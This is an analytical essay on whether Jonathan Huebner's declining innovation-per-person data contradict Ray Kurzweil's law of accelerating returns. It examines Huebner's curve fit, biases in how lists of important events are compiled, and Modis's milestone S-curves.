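# Declining Innovation per Person as a Challenge to Accelerating Returns

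## What accelerating returns claims, and what a falling innovation rate would show

Accelerating returns is the claim that technological progress feeds on itself, so its pace keeps rising. The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented it as a law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He used it to predict that before the middle of the twenty-first century, change will come so fast that it will seem to break the continuity of human history, an event he calls the Singularity. The physicist Jonathan Huebner reported an opposing trend in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took a historical list of important events in science and technology, divided the yearly number by the world's population, and found that this rate peaked in the nineteenth century and declined through the twentieth.

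The two claims look like a flat contradiction. Whether they are depends on what each man was measuring.

### What Kurzweil says is accelerating

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and he thinks both speed up because each stage uses the more capable methods produced by the last. His example, in a statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), is the computer. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand; by 2004, computers worked out many details of their successors' design. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into improving a technology once it becomes more cost-effective, so its growth rate also rises.

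Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives two rates for accelerating returns. It claims that the rate of paradigm shift, meaning fundamental changes of technical approach, doubles every decade, and that the power of information technologies (their speed, capacity, bandwidth and price-performance) doubles about every year. A count of inventions bears directly on the first claim but only indirectly on the second, because a machine can become a thousand times cheaper without adding a thousand inventions to the count.

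A rate of progress that doubles every ten years compounds quickly. If the unit is a year of progress at the pace of 2000, a decade at twice that pace adds 20 years, a second decade at four times adds 40, and five years at eight times add another 40. The total is a century of progress in 25 calendar years, which is the figure Kurzweil gives. Continuing the sum to 2100 gives about 20,000 years, also his figure. This method overstates the total because it counts each decade at the pace reached only at its end; smooth compounding gives closer to 15,000. By the same measure, he puts the whole twentieth century at 20 to 25 years of progress.

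Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model, stated for computing. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a given sum of money buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W. He assumes too that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to V, since people with better computers can design better computers. Put together, with k a constant:

dW/dt = k × W

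The solution is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, so that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to N × V. Now the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and the result is what he calls double exponential growth. (The solution he prints has an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is slower than that. Solving his equation directly does give a double exponential, and the curve he fits to twentieth-century computers has that form.)

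The prediction of exponential growth depends on both of the two proportionalities. If doubling the stock of knowledge made discovery only one and a half times as fast, the yearly percentage gain would shrink as knowledge accumulated, and growth would be slower than exponential. Kurzweil defends the link from knowledge to computing power as conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For the link from computing power back to new knowledge, he offers only the general argument that better tools speed up design.

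The model is simple, so the argument depends mostly on historical evidence, which is of two kinds. The first is the performance curve. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He adds similar curves for computer memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the number of internet hosts, and notes that the economy has grown exponentially both in total and per person.

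Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth in any single technology eventually runs into a ceiling, because each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. He argues that a new approach takes over when the old one nears its ceiling. In computing he counts four such changes, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census to relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He also accepts that matter and energy must eventually limit the whole sequence, though not within this century. The online *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that he cherry-picked his technologies and left out the many that broke the pattern. One commenter there gave the example of piloted aircraft, whose speed record still dated from 1976.

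The other kind of evidence is the event list. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil plots key events in the history of life and technology, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To answer the criticism that he picked events to fit his argument, he overlays fifteen lists by different compilers and gets the same downward slope. The gap between events is the inverse of a rate, so one event every fourteen years is a fourteenth of an event per year. Kurzweil's chart therefore rests on a count of important events, as Huebner's does, but Kurzweil doesn't divide by the number of people.

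### Count, rate, stock and level

The innovation count is the number of important innovations recorded in a year. Huebner's innovation rate is that count divided by world population, in events per year per billion people. Huebner describes it as the innovation of an average person. It follows from the definition that

innovation count = world population × innovation rate

The stock is the total number of innovations so far, and each year's count is the number added that year. The level of capability is what technology can do, such as how many calculations a thousand dollars buys. The stock and the level can grow at different rates. If each innovation multiplies capability, as Kurzweil supposes, even a steady yearly count makes the level grow exponentially, while the stock grows only linearly. Huebner uses "level of technology" to mean the stock, which he expresses as a percentage of the total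 he expects people ever to reach.

Because the count is a product, it can rise while the rate falls. Here is an invented case.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Innovation count (events per year) | 10 | 20 |
| Innovation rate (events per year per billion people) | 10 | 6.7 |

If population triples while the number of innovations per year doubles, the rate per person falls by a third. One could then fairly say both that progress has sped up, because twice as many new things arrive each year, and that the average person has become less inventive.

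Whether growth is exponential also depends on the size of the existing stock. Suppose the two years are a century apart and the stock grows from 500 innovations to 2,000 in between. Ten new events in the earlier year add 2 percent to the stock, and twenty in the later year add 1 percent, so the yearly count doubles while the stock's growth rate halves. Exponential growth requires the rate to stay at 2 percent, which would take 40 events in the later year, or about 13 per billion people. That is a third more per person than in the earlier year.

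Exponential growth needs rising output per person when the population grows more slowly than the stock. In that last step, the stock quadrupled while the population only tripled, so output per person had to rise. If the population had also quadrupled, constant output per person would have been enough.

Huebner's data follow the same pattern as the invented case. He states that there were more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but that world population grew by a larger proportion, from 1,625 million in 1900 to 6,120 million in 2000 on the figures he cites. His finding is therefore compatible with the number of innovations rising every year, and quoting it as "innovation is declining", without "per person", misstates it.

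A falling rate of innovation per person matters even while the total count is rising, because only population growth can then keep the count from falling. Huebner notes that the percentage growth of world population peaked in 1963. If population levels off while the rate keeps falling, the count must fall too.

### Huebner's premise

Huebner compares two simplified cases. In the first, technology has an economic limit, which is the total of all innovations that will ever be worth making. With a constant population, the innovation rate then follows a bell curve. It starts near zero at the dawn of civilization, peaks when people have made half of the innovations they will ever make, and falls back towards zero. In the second case, there is no limit, or it is too far off to matter. Huebner writes that the rate should then increase exponentially, with minor deviations for events such as wars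 and economic cycles, because people with a wider base of existing technology to use become steadily better at producing more. A plot of the innovation rate over time should therefore show which case describes the real world.

This is a demanding standard, since it requires an exponential rise in output per person, whereas Kurzweil's law concerns the pace of technology as a whole. But it is a reasonable one, because Kurzweil's model also implies some form of rising output per unit of effort. In the model, the knowledge that each dollar of spending adds is proportional to V, which grows exponentially. His ten-year doubling implies rising output as well. It amounts to growth of about 7 percent a year, while population grew by an average of about 1.3 percent a year over the twentieth century. If recorded innovations had kept pace with the doubling, the rate per person would have risen by more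 than 5 percent a year for as long as the doubling lasted. A falling rate would be hard to reconcile with the law, provided that recorded innovations are a fair measure of progress.

The inference from a falling rate to a limit is weaker. Besides Huebner's two worlds, there is a possible third, in which there is always more to invent but each invention takes more work than the last. For example, a constant population might produce ten innovations a year after ten years, one a year after a hundred, and one every ten years after a thousand. If that pattern continues, the rate falls forever, but the total number of innovations still grows without limit, though more and more slowly. Huebner allows that the data might reflect a limit of the human brain instead of an economic limit of technology.

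Applying the test to history also means using world population as a proxy for inventive effort, although most people never invent anything, and entries in a reference book as a proxy for additions to knowledge. Either proxy could by itself make the measured rate fall. Historians' lists, patent records, performance curves and figures for output per researcher are evidence about whether that happened, and about whether the premise was credible in the first place.

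Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, collected early reactions to Huebner's finding for the magazine New Scientist. Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary and therefore no measure of innovation, though he published fifteen lists of his own that same year. John Smart, of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a California think tank, accepted the finding but thought that innovation was moving into machines, where chroniclers no longer notice it.

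Theodore Modis, a Swiss physicist and futurologist, had merged events from many lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil's book reproduces as evidence of acceleration. But Modis told Adler that the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind, and that the pace would decline as slowly as it had risen. His *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005) explains the falling rate of innovation per person by who is counted in the denominator, since the people who produce innovations make up a shrinking share of the world's population.

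In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, published an essay called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 2045, because one of the main routes to it, a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, would need a massive acceleration of science. They expected science to meet a "complexity brake" instead, as deeper understanding demands ever more specialized knowledge. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that they had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. Their argument still challenges the central part of the 2001 essay's model. A complexity brake would weaken the effect of existing knowledge on the creation of new knowledge, and Kurzweil's equation gives an exponential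 only if that effect stays at full strength.

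## Huebner's count of important events per person, 1453 to 2003

Huebner took his events from *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book that Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans published in 2004. It lists 8,583 important events in date order. He used only the 7,198 events from 1453 onward, the period after what he calls the end of the Dark Ages. He conceded that any choice of important events is subjective, but argued that a list is still useful if its compilers apply the same standard throughout.

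Huebner combined three sources for population: Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's historical atlas up to 1900, United Nations estimates from 1910 to 1940, and US Census Bureau figures from 1950 on. The older estimates, which the Census Bureau lists side by side, differ considerably. For 1850 they range from 1,128 million to 1,402 million, and McEvedy and Jones give 1,200 million. Using a different source could therefore lower the innovation rate for that year by as much as 14 percent or raise it by as much as 6 percent.

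The paper's central plot shows the number of events per person, averaged over decades. The rate climbs unevenly from the fifteenth century, with a bump in the second half of the seventeenth, when Isaac Newton was working. It peaks in the decade around 1845 and then declines through the twentieth century. Adler reported that by the time of publication it was about seven events per year per billion people, the same as in 1600.

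Huebner also sees a link with war but doesn't test it. The rate dipped during both world wars, and the Newton-era bump came between periods of heavy fighting. He describes the 1840s as a decade with no major wars, though the United States and Mexico fought one from 1846 to 1848.

### The bell curve and its constants

Huebner then fitted a smooth curve to the yearly figures. For his simplified case of an economic limit and a constant population, the bell curve is a Gaussian, the one familiar from statistics:

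r = (k / σ) × exp{−(t − μ)² / 2σ²}

Here r is the innovation rate, t is the year, μ is the year the bell curve peaks, σ is the curve's width (the standard deviation, in years) and k sets its overall size. "Exp" means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. That power is zero at the peak and becomes more negative further from it, so the rate falls symmetrically on either side.

Real population has grown enormously, so he needed an adjustment. He reasoned that a larger population would produce a higher and narrower bell, and assumed that the width shrinks as a power of population:

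σ = C₁ × P^(−C₂)

P is world population in billions, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Substituting this into the bell curve and renaming the constants gives the formula he fitted:

r = k₁ × P^k₂ × exp{−k₃ × [P^k₂ × (t − μ)]²}

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Innovation rate, in events per year per billion people | |
| P | World population in the year t, in billions | |
| t | Calendar year | |
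| k₁ | Height of the bell for a population of one billion | 15.11 |
| k₂ | How strongly population raises and narrows the bell | 0.3078 |
| k₃ | How quickly the rate falls away from the centre | 0.00001732 |
| μ | Centre of the bell | 1832 |

Huebner fitted the four constants to the yearly rates from 1453 to 2003 by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data.

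The value of k₃ corresponds to a width of about 170 years in a world of one billion people and 98 years in a world of six billion. The same formula therefore gives a curve that is broad and gradual in Newton's time but steep today.

With a constant population, the fitted rate would peak in 1832. But population was growing by about 0.6 percent a year in the later nineteenth century, which raises the factor P^k₂ in the formula. The fitted rate therefore keeps rising until 1873, when the fall in the exponential factor offsets the effect of population growth. This date, which appears in the paper's abstract, comes from the fitted curve. The highest decade in the data was a generation earlier. The curve is also very flat near its peak. The formula gives 15.8 events per billion people in 1845, 16.1 in 1873 and 15.7 in 1900, so a small change in the constants could move the peak by decades.

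### Turning the rate back into a count

Multiplying the fitted rate by population gives the number of events per year that the curve implies. For 1873, steady growth between McEvedy and Jones's figures for 1850 and 1900 puts world population at 1.38 billion. Then:

- P^k₂ = 1.38^0.3078 = 1.104
- 1873 is 41 years after 1832, and 1.104 × 41 = 45.3
- 45.3² × 0.00001732 = 0.0355, and exp(−0.0355) = 0.965
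- r = 15.11 × 1.104 × 0.965 = 16.1 events per billion people
- innovation count = 16.1 × 1.38 = 22 events

The table below shows the results of the same steps for other years. The populations come from McEvedy and Jones up to 1900 and from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total World Population* for 1950 to 2000. The 2024 population is the recorded figure in the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

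| Year | World population (billions) | Fitted rate (events per year per billion people) | Fitted count (events per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.425 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 1600 | 0.545 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 1700 | 0.610 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| 1800 | 0.900 | 14.4 | 12.9 |
| 1850 | 1.200 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| 1873 | 1.380 | 16.1 | 22.2 |
| 1900 | 1.625 | 15.7 | 25.6 |
| 1950 | 2.557 | 13.1 | 33.6 |
| 1980 | 4.447 | 9.2 | 41.1 |
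| 2000 | 6.072 | 6.0 | 36.2 |
| 2024 | 8.141 | 2.8 | 23.0 |

The fitted number of events per year keeps rising for more than a century after the fitted rate per person peaks. It reaches its maximum of 41 around 1980, when the rate is falling by about 1.7 percent a year and population is growing just as fast. After that, the rate falls faster than population grows, so the number of events declines. The curve gives totals of about 1,900 events for the nineteenth century and 3,400 for the twentieth.

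Later writers sometimes confuse Huebner's count of innovations with his rate per person. *The Innovation Paradox*, a 2023 paper on patents and creative AI, cites him for a declining trend "based on the count of noticeable innovations in history" and leaves out the division by population. On Huebner's own curve, the count was higher in 2000 than in any year before 1950.

The paper's best-known forecast is that the fitted rate drops below three events per billion people in 2024. Huebner gives three as the highest rate of the Dark Ages, and he told Adler that the world was approaching "the 'dark ages point'". The formula gives 2024 with the population projections of the time, but 2023 with the populations that the World Bank has since recorded.

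Huebner's forecast is much less alarming when stated as a count. The curve implies 23 events in 2024, slightly more than in 1873, the supposed peak of human inventiveness, and about twenty times as many as in 1453. Adler made the same point in general terms and quoted Huebner as saying he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages.

### From the curve to 85 percent of the limit

The claim that technology is 85 percent complete comes from adding up the fitted counts. Huebner defines the level of technology in a year T as

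L(T) = 100% × (sum of P × r over all years up to T) / (sum of P × r over all years, past and future)

Huebner writes the sums as integrals, which treat time as continuous. The top line is the number of innovations the curve assigns to the past. The bottom line is the number it assigns to all of history, which is his economic limit. He distinguishes this from the physical limit set by the laws of nature. For example, people could physically dig a canal from the Pacific to the Atlantic across the continental United States, but it would never be worth the cost.

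Huebner reports the result only as percentages: 85 percent in 2004, 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. He gives neither the total number of events nor the population he assumed after 2050, where the Census Bureau's projections stop. Holding population at the 9.4 billion projected for 2050 gives the same percentages for 2004 and 2018, and a little over 94 percent for 2038. Under that assumption, the sum breaks down roughly as follows.

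| Period | Events under the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| Before 1453 | 120 |
| 1453 to 2004 | 7,160 |
| 2004 to 2050 | 1,000 |
| After 2050 | 320 |
| All time | 8,600 |

The curve's figure for 1453 to 2004 is within 1 percent of the 7,198 events Huebner started from. The other three rows are extrapolations, and the data support them to very different degrees.

The row for the distant past is wrong. Bunch and Hellemans list 1,385 events before 1453, but the curve gives only 120. Huebner acknowledges that his curve doesn't model the peak in innovation in antiquity. Oddly, the curve's limit of about 8,600 events is almost exactly the number that Bunch and Hellemans had already listed, 8,583. The error in the early count has little effect on the percentage. With the 1,385 listed events in place of the curve's 120, the world would have been at about 87 percent in 2004.

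The future rows matter far more because they make up the entire distance to the limit. They rest on no data, only on the Gaussian's shape, in which the rate falls by a larger percentage each year. If the innovation rate had levelled off at its fitted 2004 value of 5.4 events per billion people, the world would use up all the "remaining" innovations by about 2036 and then keep producing more. If the rate fell by a steady 1 percent a year from 2004, the total would come to about 12,000 events, and the world would have been only 60 percent of the way there in 2004. With a steady fall of 2.7 percent a year, roughly the fitted curve's rate of decline in 2004, the figure would be 82 percent. If the rate fell ever more slowly, there might be no limit.

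These projections all start from the same fit to past data. The data up to 2003 provide little evidence about which projection is right, so the 85 percent figure comes mostly from choosing a Gaussian.

### How much the fit can bear

The paper's abstract states that the model with an economic limit "best fits" the data. To support that, one would want to fit a model without a limit to the same events and compare the errors. Huebner doesn't do this. His exponential rival is

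L = 1.960 × 1.006963^(T − 1452)

which is a level of technology that grows by 0.6963 percent a year. He obtained it by a least squares fit to the rising part of his own curve, between 1453 and 1873, and not to the events themselves. He then plotted both curves and pointed out that they diverge from the middle of the twentieth century. The exponential never had a chance to fit the later data, because he gave it none. He reports no measure of goodness of fit for either curve.

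The rival's behavior also undercuts his test. Taking 8,600 events as 100 percent, the rival implies the following innovation rates.

| Year | Bell curve (events per year per billion people) | Exponential level (events per year per billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| 1920 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| 1950 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| 1980 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 2000 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

A technology that grows exponentially without limit would also show a falling rate of innovation per person after about 1920, because world population then began to grow faster than 0.7 percent a year. Huebner's limitless curve therefore lacks the exponential rise per person that his premise requires.

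The actual decline does seem steeper than the exponential curve. For the 1990s, the last decade he plotted, the bell curve gives about 6.7 events per billion people and the exponential about 8.9, compared with a reported figure of about seven. This is some evidence for a slowdown beyond the effect of population, but the comparison favors the bell curve, because he fitted it to data through the 1990s and fitted the exponential only to the years before 1874. The figures clearly rule out a rate per person that rises exponentially through the twentieth century, but many shapes other than the bell curve remain possible.

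A further problem is that Huebner's formula makes the limit on innovations depend on population. The number of innovations worth making ought to be roughly the same however many people are looking for them. But he treats k as fixed, which fixes the eventual output per billion people, not the total. A constant population of one billion would eventually produce about 6,400 innovations, and a constant two billion would produce twice that. One could argue that a bigger market makes more inventions worthwhile, but Huebner does not, and the limit would then move as the population grows.

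The formula also depends on the current population but not on how many innovations people have already made. From about 2020 on, a larger population therefore lowers the total number of innovations it predicts. For 2050, a population of 9.4 billion gives about 11 events a year, and 12 billion gives about 9. A larger population might well exhaust a fixed stock of innovations sooner, but only by producing more of them first. A model in which each year's count depended on how many innovations were left would capture that.

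In the 1450s the curve implies only about one event a year, and the world had less than 0.4 billion people, so one extra entry in the book raises that year's measured rate by more than 2.5 events per billion. Huebner notes that the yearly figures vary a lot, but he gives no margins of error for the four constants or for anything he derives from them.

Work on S-curves suggests how large those margins might be. The running total of events under a bell curve is an S-curve, and the economic limit is its ceiling. *Forecasting: theory and practice*, a 2020 survey, warns that fitting procedures for the logistic, the most common S-curve, tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as they can. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) simulated a logistic with a true ceiling of 1, sampled five noisy points from before its midpoint, and estimated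 the ceiling without knowing the growth rate. The estimate averaged 0.88 over 500 repetitions, and any single estimate was far less certain than the average.

Those warnings apply most strongly to data from the early part of a curve, and by Huebner's estimate the world passed the midpoint around 1921. The best argument for believing a figure like his is that more complete data can give a precise ceiling. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic to the cumulative output of US crude oil from traditional extraction. The data cover 85 percent of the curve, coincidentally the same share Huebner claims, and the uncertainty on the ceiling is only 2.8 percent either way.

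The 85 percent estimate holds only if the S-curve is the right shape. Geology gives an independent reason to expect a ceiling for an oil province, which contains a finite amount of oil, but whether technology has a ceiling is the question in dispute. The 85 percent figure can't be used as evidence for the fit, because it was calculated from the fit.

### Two explanations for the decline

The economic limit is one of two reasons Huebner offers for why people might have become less innovative on average. He explained it to Adler by comparing technology to a tree whose trunk and major branches are large fields such as transport and energy. He said people are now filling in twigs and leaves, and he suspected that they had already found most of the major branches.

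Huebner also proposes that the human brain limits the rate of innovation. People now receive far more information than they can process, he writes, so giving them more won't make them more inventive. In that case, he suggests, a new invention might raise the rate again, such as tools that filter and prioritize information, improvements to the brain's capacity, artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered organism of high intelligence.

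These explanations have quite different consequences, and his data can't separate them. If the brain is the constraint, the integral measures how much unaided people would eventually invent, not how much there is left to invent, so the remaining 15 percent would be no guide to a world with better tools for thought. Yet Huebner concludes that the world is about 85 percent of the way to "this limit", whichever explanation is correct.

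Huebner writes that he did not intend to predict precisely when the rate would reach a given level, because the data contain unknown uncertainties, and that he wanted only to show that it was declining rapidly. Later retellings tend to drop this caveat. It is a sensible reading of his evidence, although the abstract gives the dates 2018 and 2038 without any such warning. Two of his forecast dates, 2018 and 2024, have now passed. The World Bank's population figures can update his formula for those years, but to test it, someone would have to continue Bunch and Hellemans's list past 2003 and judge the new events by the standard they applied to the old ones.

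## How lists of important innovations are made

Huebner's innovation count uses 7,198 events that Bunch and Hellemans considered worth printing. Huebner doesn't describe their selection rules or check whether they applied the same rules to 1550 as to 1990. He assumes they did, and defends using such a list with an analogy to gross domestic product. If economists had no prices, only a historical list of important products, they could still divide the yearly number of products by population to get a cruder index of economic health.

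A subjective standard for choosing events distorts the trend only if the standard changes over time, in which case it can create a false peak or hide a real one. If Bunch and Hellemans had overlooked a third of the important events in every century, Huebner's rate would be a third too low throughout but would still peak in the same year.

### How the standard could change

Huebner thinks that any change in the standard hides part of the decline. He believes that more of the recent entries are improvements to existing technology, while the nineteenth century produced more fundamentally new things. His example is the space shuttle, which accounts for 37 events between 1981 and 2003. The first mission demonstrated new technology, but some people might call the later ones marginal improvements and say that including them is double counting. He argues that the rate would fall even faster if all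 such entries were deleted.

Huebner's fitted curve implies about 900 events for 1981 to 2003, so deleting 36 shuttle entries lowers the total by only about 4 percent. To show that deletions make the decline steeper, he would also have to remove minor improvements from the nineteenth century, such as later models of steam locomotive, and he gives no count of those.

Compilers can also lump many changes into one entry. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports Smart's remark that a Model T and a Toyota Prius have very different technologies under the hood, though a list may credit only "the automobile". Shuttle flights are easy to list because each has a launch date and press coverage, but a chronology will tend to leave out decades of gradual improvement in engines, which have neither.

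Page limits probably lower the counts of recent innovations. If more happens each year but a book can't grow to match, the compilers must either drop old events or become stricter about new ones. Historians who want to explain how ideas developed can't easily drop the early steps.

Limited attention has the same effect. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, shares a reader's hypothetical example in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*. In the example, writers a few centuries ago produced 100 serious books a year, and 50 of them got proper attention. Today writers produce 10,000, and reviewers can cover only 500. Even if 5,000 of the new books are as good as the old 50, a list of well-regarded books will show a tenfold increase, although the number of books that good has increased a hundredfold.

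Karnofsky thinks overwhelmed critics are probably a big part of why acclaimed work hasn't kept up with the number of people trying to produce it, but not the whole reason. If they were the whole reason, the few works that still reached the top would come from a much larger pool and should be more acclaimed than the old masterpieces. He finds instead that the top works on most of his lists come from early in a field's history.

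Counts of recent innovations can be too low or too high. Compilers may miss a recent discovery because its consequences haven't appeared yet, or include a recent event that will look trivial in fifty years. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton calls the tendency of more recent work to get more recognition "epochcentric bias."

Comparing two editions of the same list can reveal such a bias. Karnofsky quotes the economist Matt Clancy on Rolling Stone's lists of the 500 best songs, from 2004 and 2021. Both put the peak of music a few decades in the past, but the distribution of songs on the 2021 list is shifted about seven years later. The peak's position therefore seems to depend partly on when the voters were young. Clancy found no such shift in the Sight and Sound film poll, where the average release year of the top ten has stayed around 1945. The same comparison would work for a chronology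 of science if its compilers repeated the exercise a generation later, though critics of songs and films aren't historians of technology.

If bias alone explained Huebner's decline, and the true rate had stayed at its 1873 level of 16 important events per billion people, Bunch and Hellemans would have missed about 19 percent of the important events in 1950 and 63 percent in 2000. A modest change in their standard could account for the fall up to 1950. After that, the change would have to be drastic, since they listed about 36 events for 2000 and there would really have been about 98. Lack of hindsight is also a poor explanation for the earlier part of the fall, because they were judging 1950 from half a century later.

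### The "arbitrary" objection

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary. He was right in one respect, because nobody has shown that the entries represent equal amounts of progress. Huebner counts a routine shuttle flight as much as the first one. But arbitrary choices produce errors in both directions, which largely average out over thousands of events. To attribute a century of decline to the list, Kurzweil needed to identify a bias that grew with time, and he didn't.

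Huebner's best-known defense of the list was a reply to Smart, who had argued that machines now make innovations people don't see. Huebner answered that it doesn't matter whether humans or machines innovate, and that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, "then it is probably a minor event".

Huebner's rate measures the innovations that chroniclers notice, and that is a reasonable quantity to study. It is weaker as evidence of how much innovation occurred, because it assumes that historians notice important events equally reliably in every period, which is the point in dispute. Many minor improvements can also add up to a large change without each being listed in a chronology, as when each new computer is slightly cheaper than the last.

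### The milestone lists behind acceleration

Kurzweil's own chart of shrinking gaps between key events is open to the objection he made to Huebner, and it is more sensitive to the compiler's choices. Adding an event to Huebner's list raises one year's count by one, but adding an event in the middle of a gap on Kurzweil's chart splits that gap in half, which doubles the apparent pace of change for that period.

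Kurzweil's fifteen lists include the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and lists from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, all of which Modis had already collected. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) describes how he collected his lists. He first analyzed 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice could be biased. He then searched the internet and other sources for lists by independent authors, kept twelve, and added a thirteenth of his own.

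Most of the twelve lists weren't made for this purpose. Only the biochemist Paul Boyer was answering Modis's request to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. Sagan and the museum, for example, wanted to put events into a time perspective. The museum's list ends with Columbus's voyage, and Britannica's with the arrival of modern humans 100,000 years ago. These lists are evidence about the pace of evolution and early culture, but not about whether technology has sped up since the Industrial Revolution.

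Of the twelve lists, only Sagan's reached into the twentieth century. It compresses cosmic history into one calendar year, so its final entry combines modern science, space exploration and weapons capable of destroying humanity. Modis gives this sparse coverage of the twentieth century as one of his two reasons for writing his own list, which he acknowledges the other twelve influenced to some extent. The most recent part of his chart therefore depends almost entirely on his own judgment.

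Modis sorted the 302 dates in the lists into time intervals that get longer further back in time, choosing each interval to capture one cluster of dates. The peaks of the clusters became his 28 canonical milestones.

A list of milestones can show acceleration even if nothing sped up. Suppose a compiler picks one event each time the distance from the present halves: 1,600 years ago, then 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50. The gaps are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years, which form a straight downward line on Kurzweil's logarithmic axes. A compiler who did the same in 1900 would have found change speeding up towards 1900. Modis noticed something similar in Sagan's list, where the choice of events seems to follow the calendar's divisions rather than the spacing of the events.

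This form of recency bias also affects Huebner's count. If compilers record the recent past in more detail than earlier periods, the milestone charts exaggerate acceleration and Huebner's count understates the decline. If they record it in less detail, the charts understate acceleration and his count exaggerates the decline.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis turned the gaps into a measure of complexity. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by how long the system then lasts unchanged. If all milestones are equally important, with importance I, the complexity added by milestone number i is

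ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where ΔTᵢ is the time until the next milestone. Since I is constant, this is Kurzweil's gap turned upside down. Modis then fitted two curves to these values. One is an exponential, and the other is the rate of growth along a logistic S-curve. He plotted both against the milestone's number in the sequence, because on a scale of years the recent milestones crowd together too closely to fit.

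The curves are almost identical until the last few milestones, but they lead to very different forecasts.

| Future milestone | Wait since the one before, S-curve (years) | Wait since the one before, exponential (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 38 | 13.4 |
| Second | 45 | 6.3 |
| Third | 69 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 124 | 1.4 |

If growth follows an S-curve, complexity grew fastest around 1990, and milestones will now arrive further and further apart. If growth is exponential, the wait for each milestone is 47 percent as long as the one before. Even infinitely many such waits would add up to only about 25 years, so every milestone that could ever happen would have happened by the mid-2020s. Modis thought this was absurd and counted it as a common-sense argument for the S-curve.

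Modis also reported a confidence level of 70 percent for the S-curve and 30 percent for the exponential. Each figure is how often random error would produce a misfit at least as large if that curve were true, not the probability that the curve is correct, so 30 percent is no reason to reject the exponential. A direct comparison of the two fits supports Modis better. Chi-squared, the standard measure of misfit, is 20.2 for the S-curve and 28.3 for the exponential. The S-curve has one more constant to adjust, but chance alone would rarely produce an improvement that large from one constant. However, the evidence comes from the recent milestones, where the data are mostly his own. He had only one entry for each milestone of the last hundred years, and he arbitrarily gave those milestones the average error of the others.

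A reviewer pointed Modis to Richard Coren's list of 13 events. The S-curve fitted to it has its midpoint around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, but conceded that it must be a coincidence. The 130-year difference is tiny on a scale of 15 billion years but large for judging whether technology is speeding up today.

Two decades later, Modis, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, compared the forecasts with events. The exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The S-curve put the next one around 2033. (The 2002 paper gives 2038, because it counts the 38 years from 2000 instead of from the last milestone, the internet and the human genome, in 1995.)

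In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) added AI as a milestone comparable in importance to the internet, and he expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. If AI qualifies, it arrived at least eight years before the date his S-curve had predicted. The exponential curve also predicted poorly, since it required three milestones by 2018 and many more soon after. The measured accuracy of these forecasts depends on whether Modis counts AI, which he decides by his own judgment rather than by an independent rule.

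Modis has also kept placing the peak of his curve near the time of writing. In 2002 he put it about ten years in the past, and in 2025 "around our times". *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) again finds that complexity may be at its historical maximum. He may be right each time, since a broad peak could last for decades. But a compiler who sees the recent past in the most detail would also keep finding the peak close to his own time.

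### How far independent lists agree

The best-known independent list is in the political scientist Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* (2003). An essay by Murray, reposted by Euroblogger (2003), describes inventories of people and events drawn from major histories and encyclopedic sources, covering 800 BC to 1950. Murray scored each person from 1 to 100 based on how much space the reference works gave them. About 4,000 people qualified.

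Murray chose the end date to avoid the worst of epochcentric bias, according to a summary of the book by nomagicpill. The online notes *Scientific stagnation* report that he also used only references written after 1950, so every author had at least some distance from the people in question. Because of the end date, his data can't confirm or refute the fall in Huebner's fitted rate from 13 events per billion people to 6 during the second half of the twentieth century.

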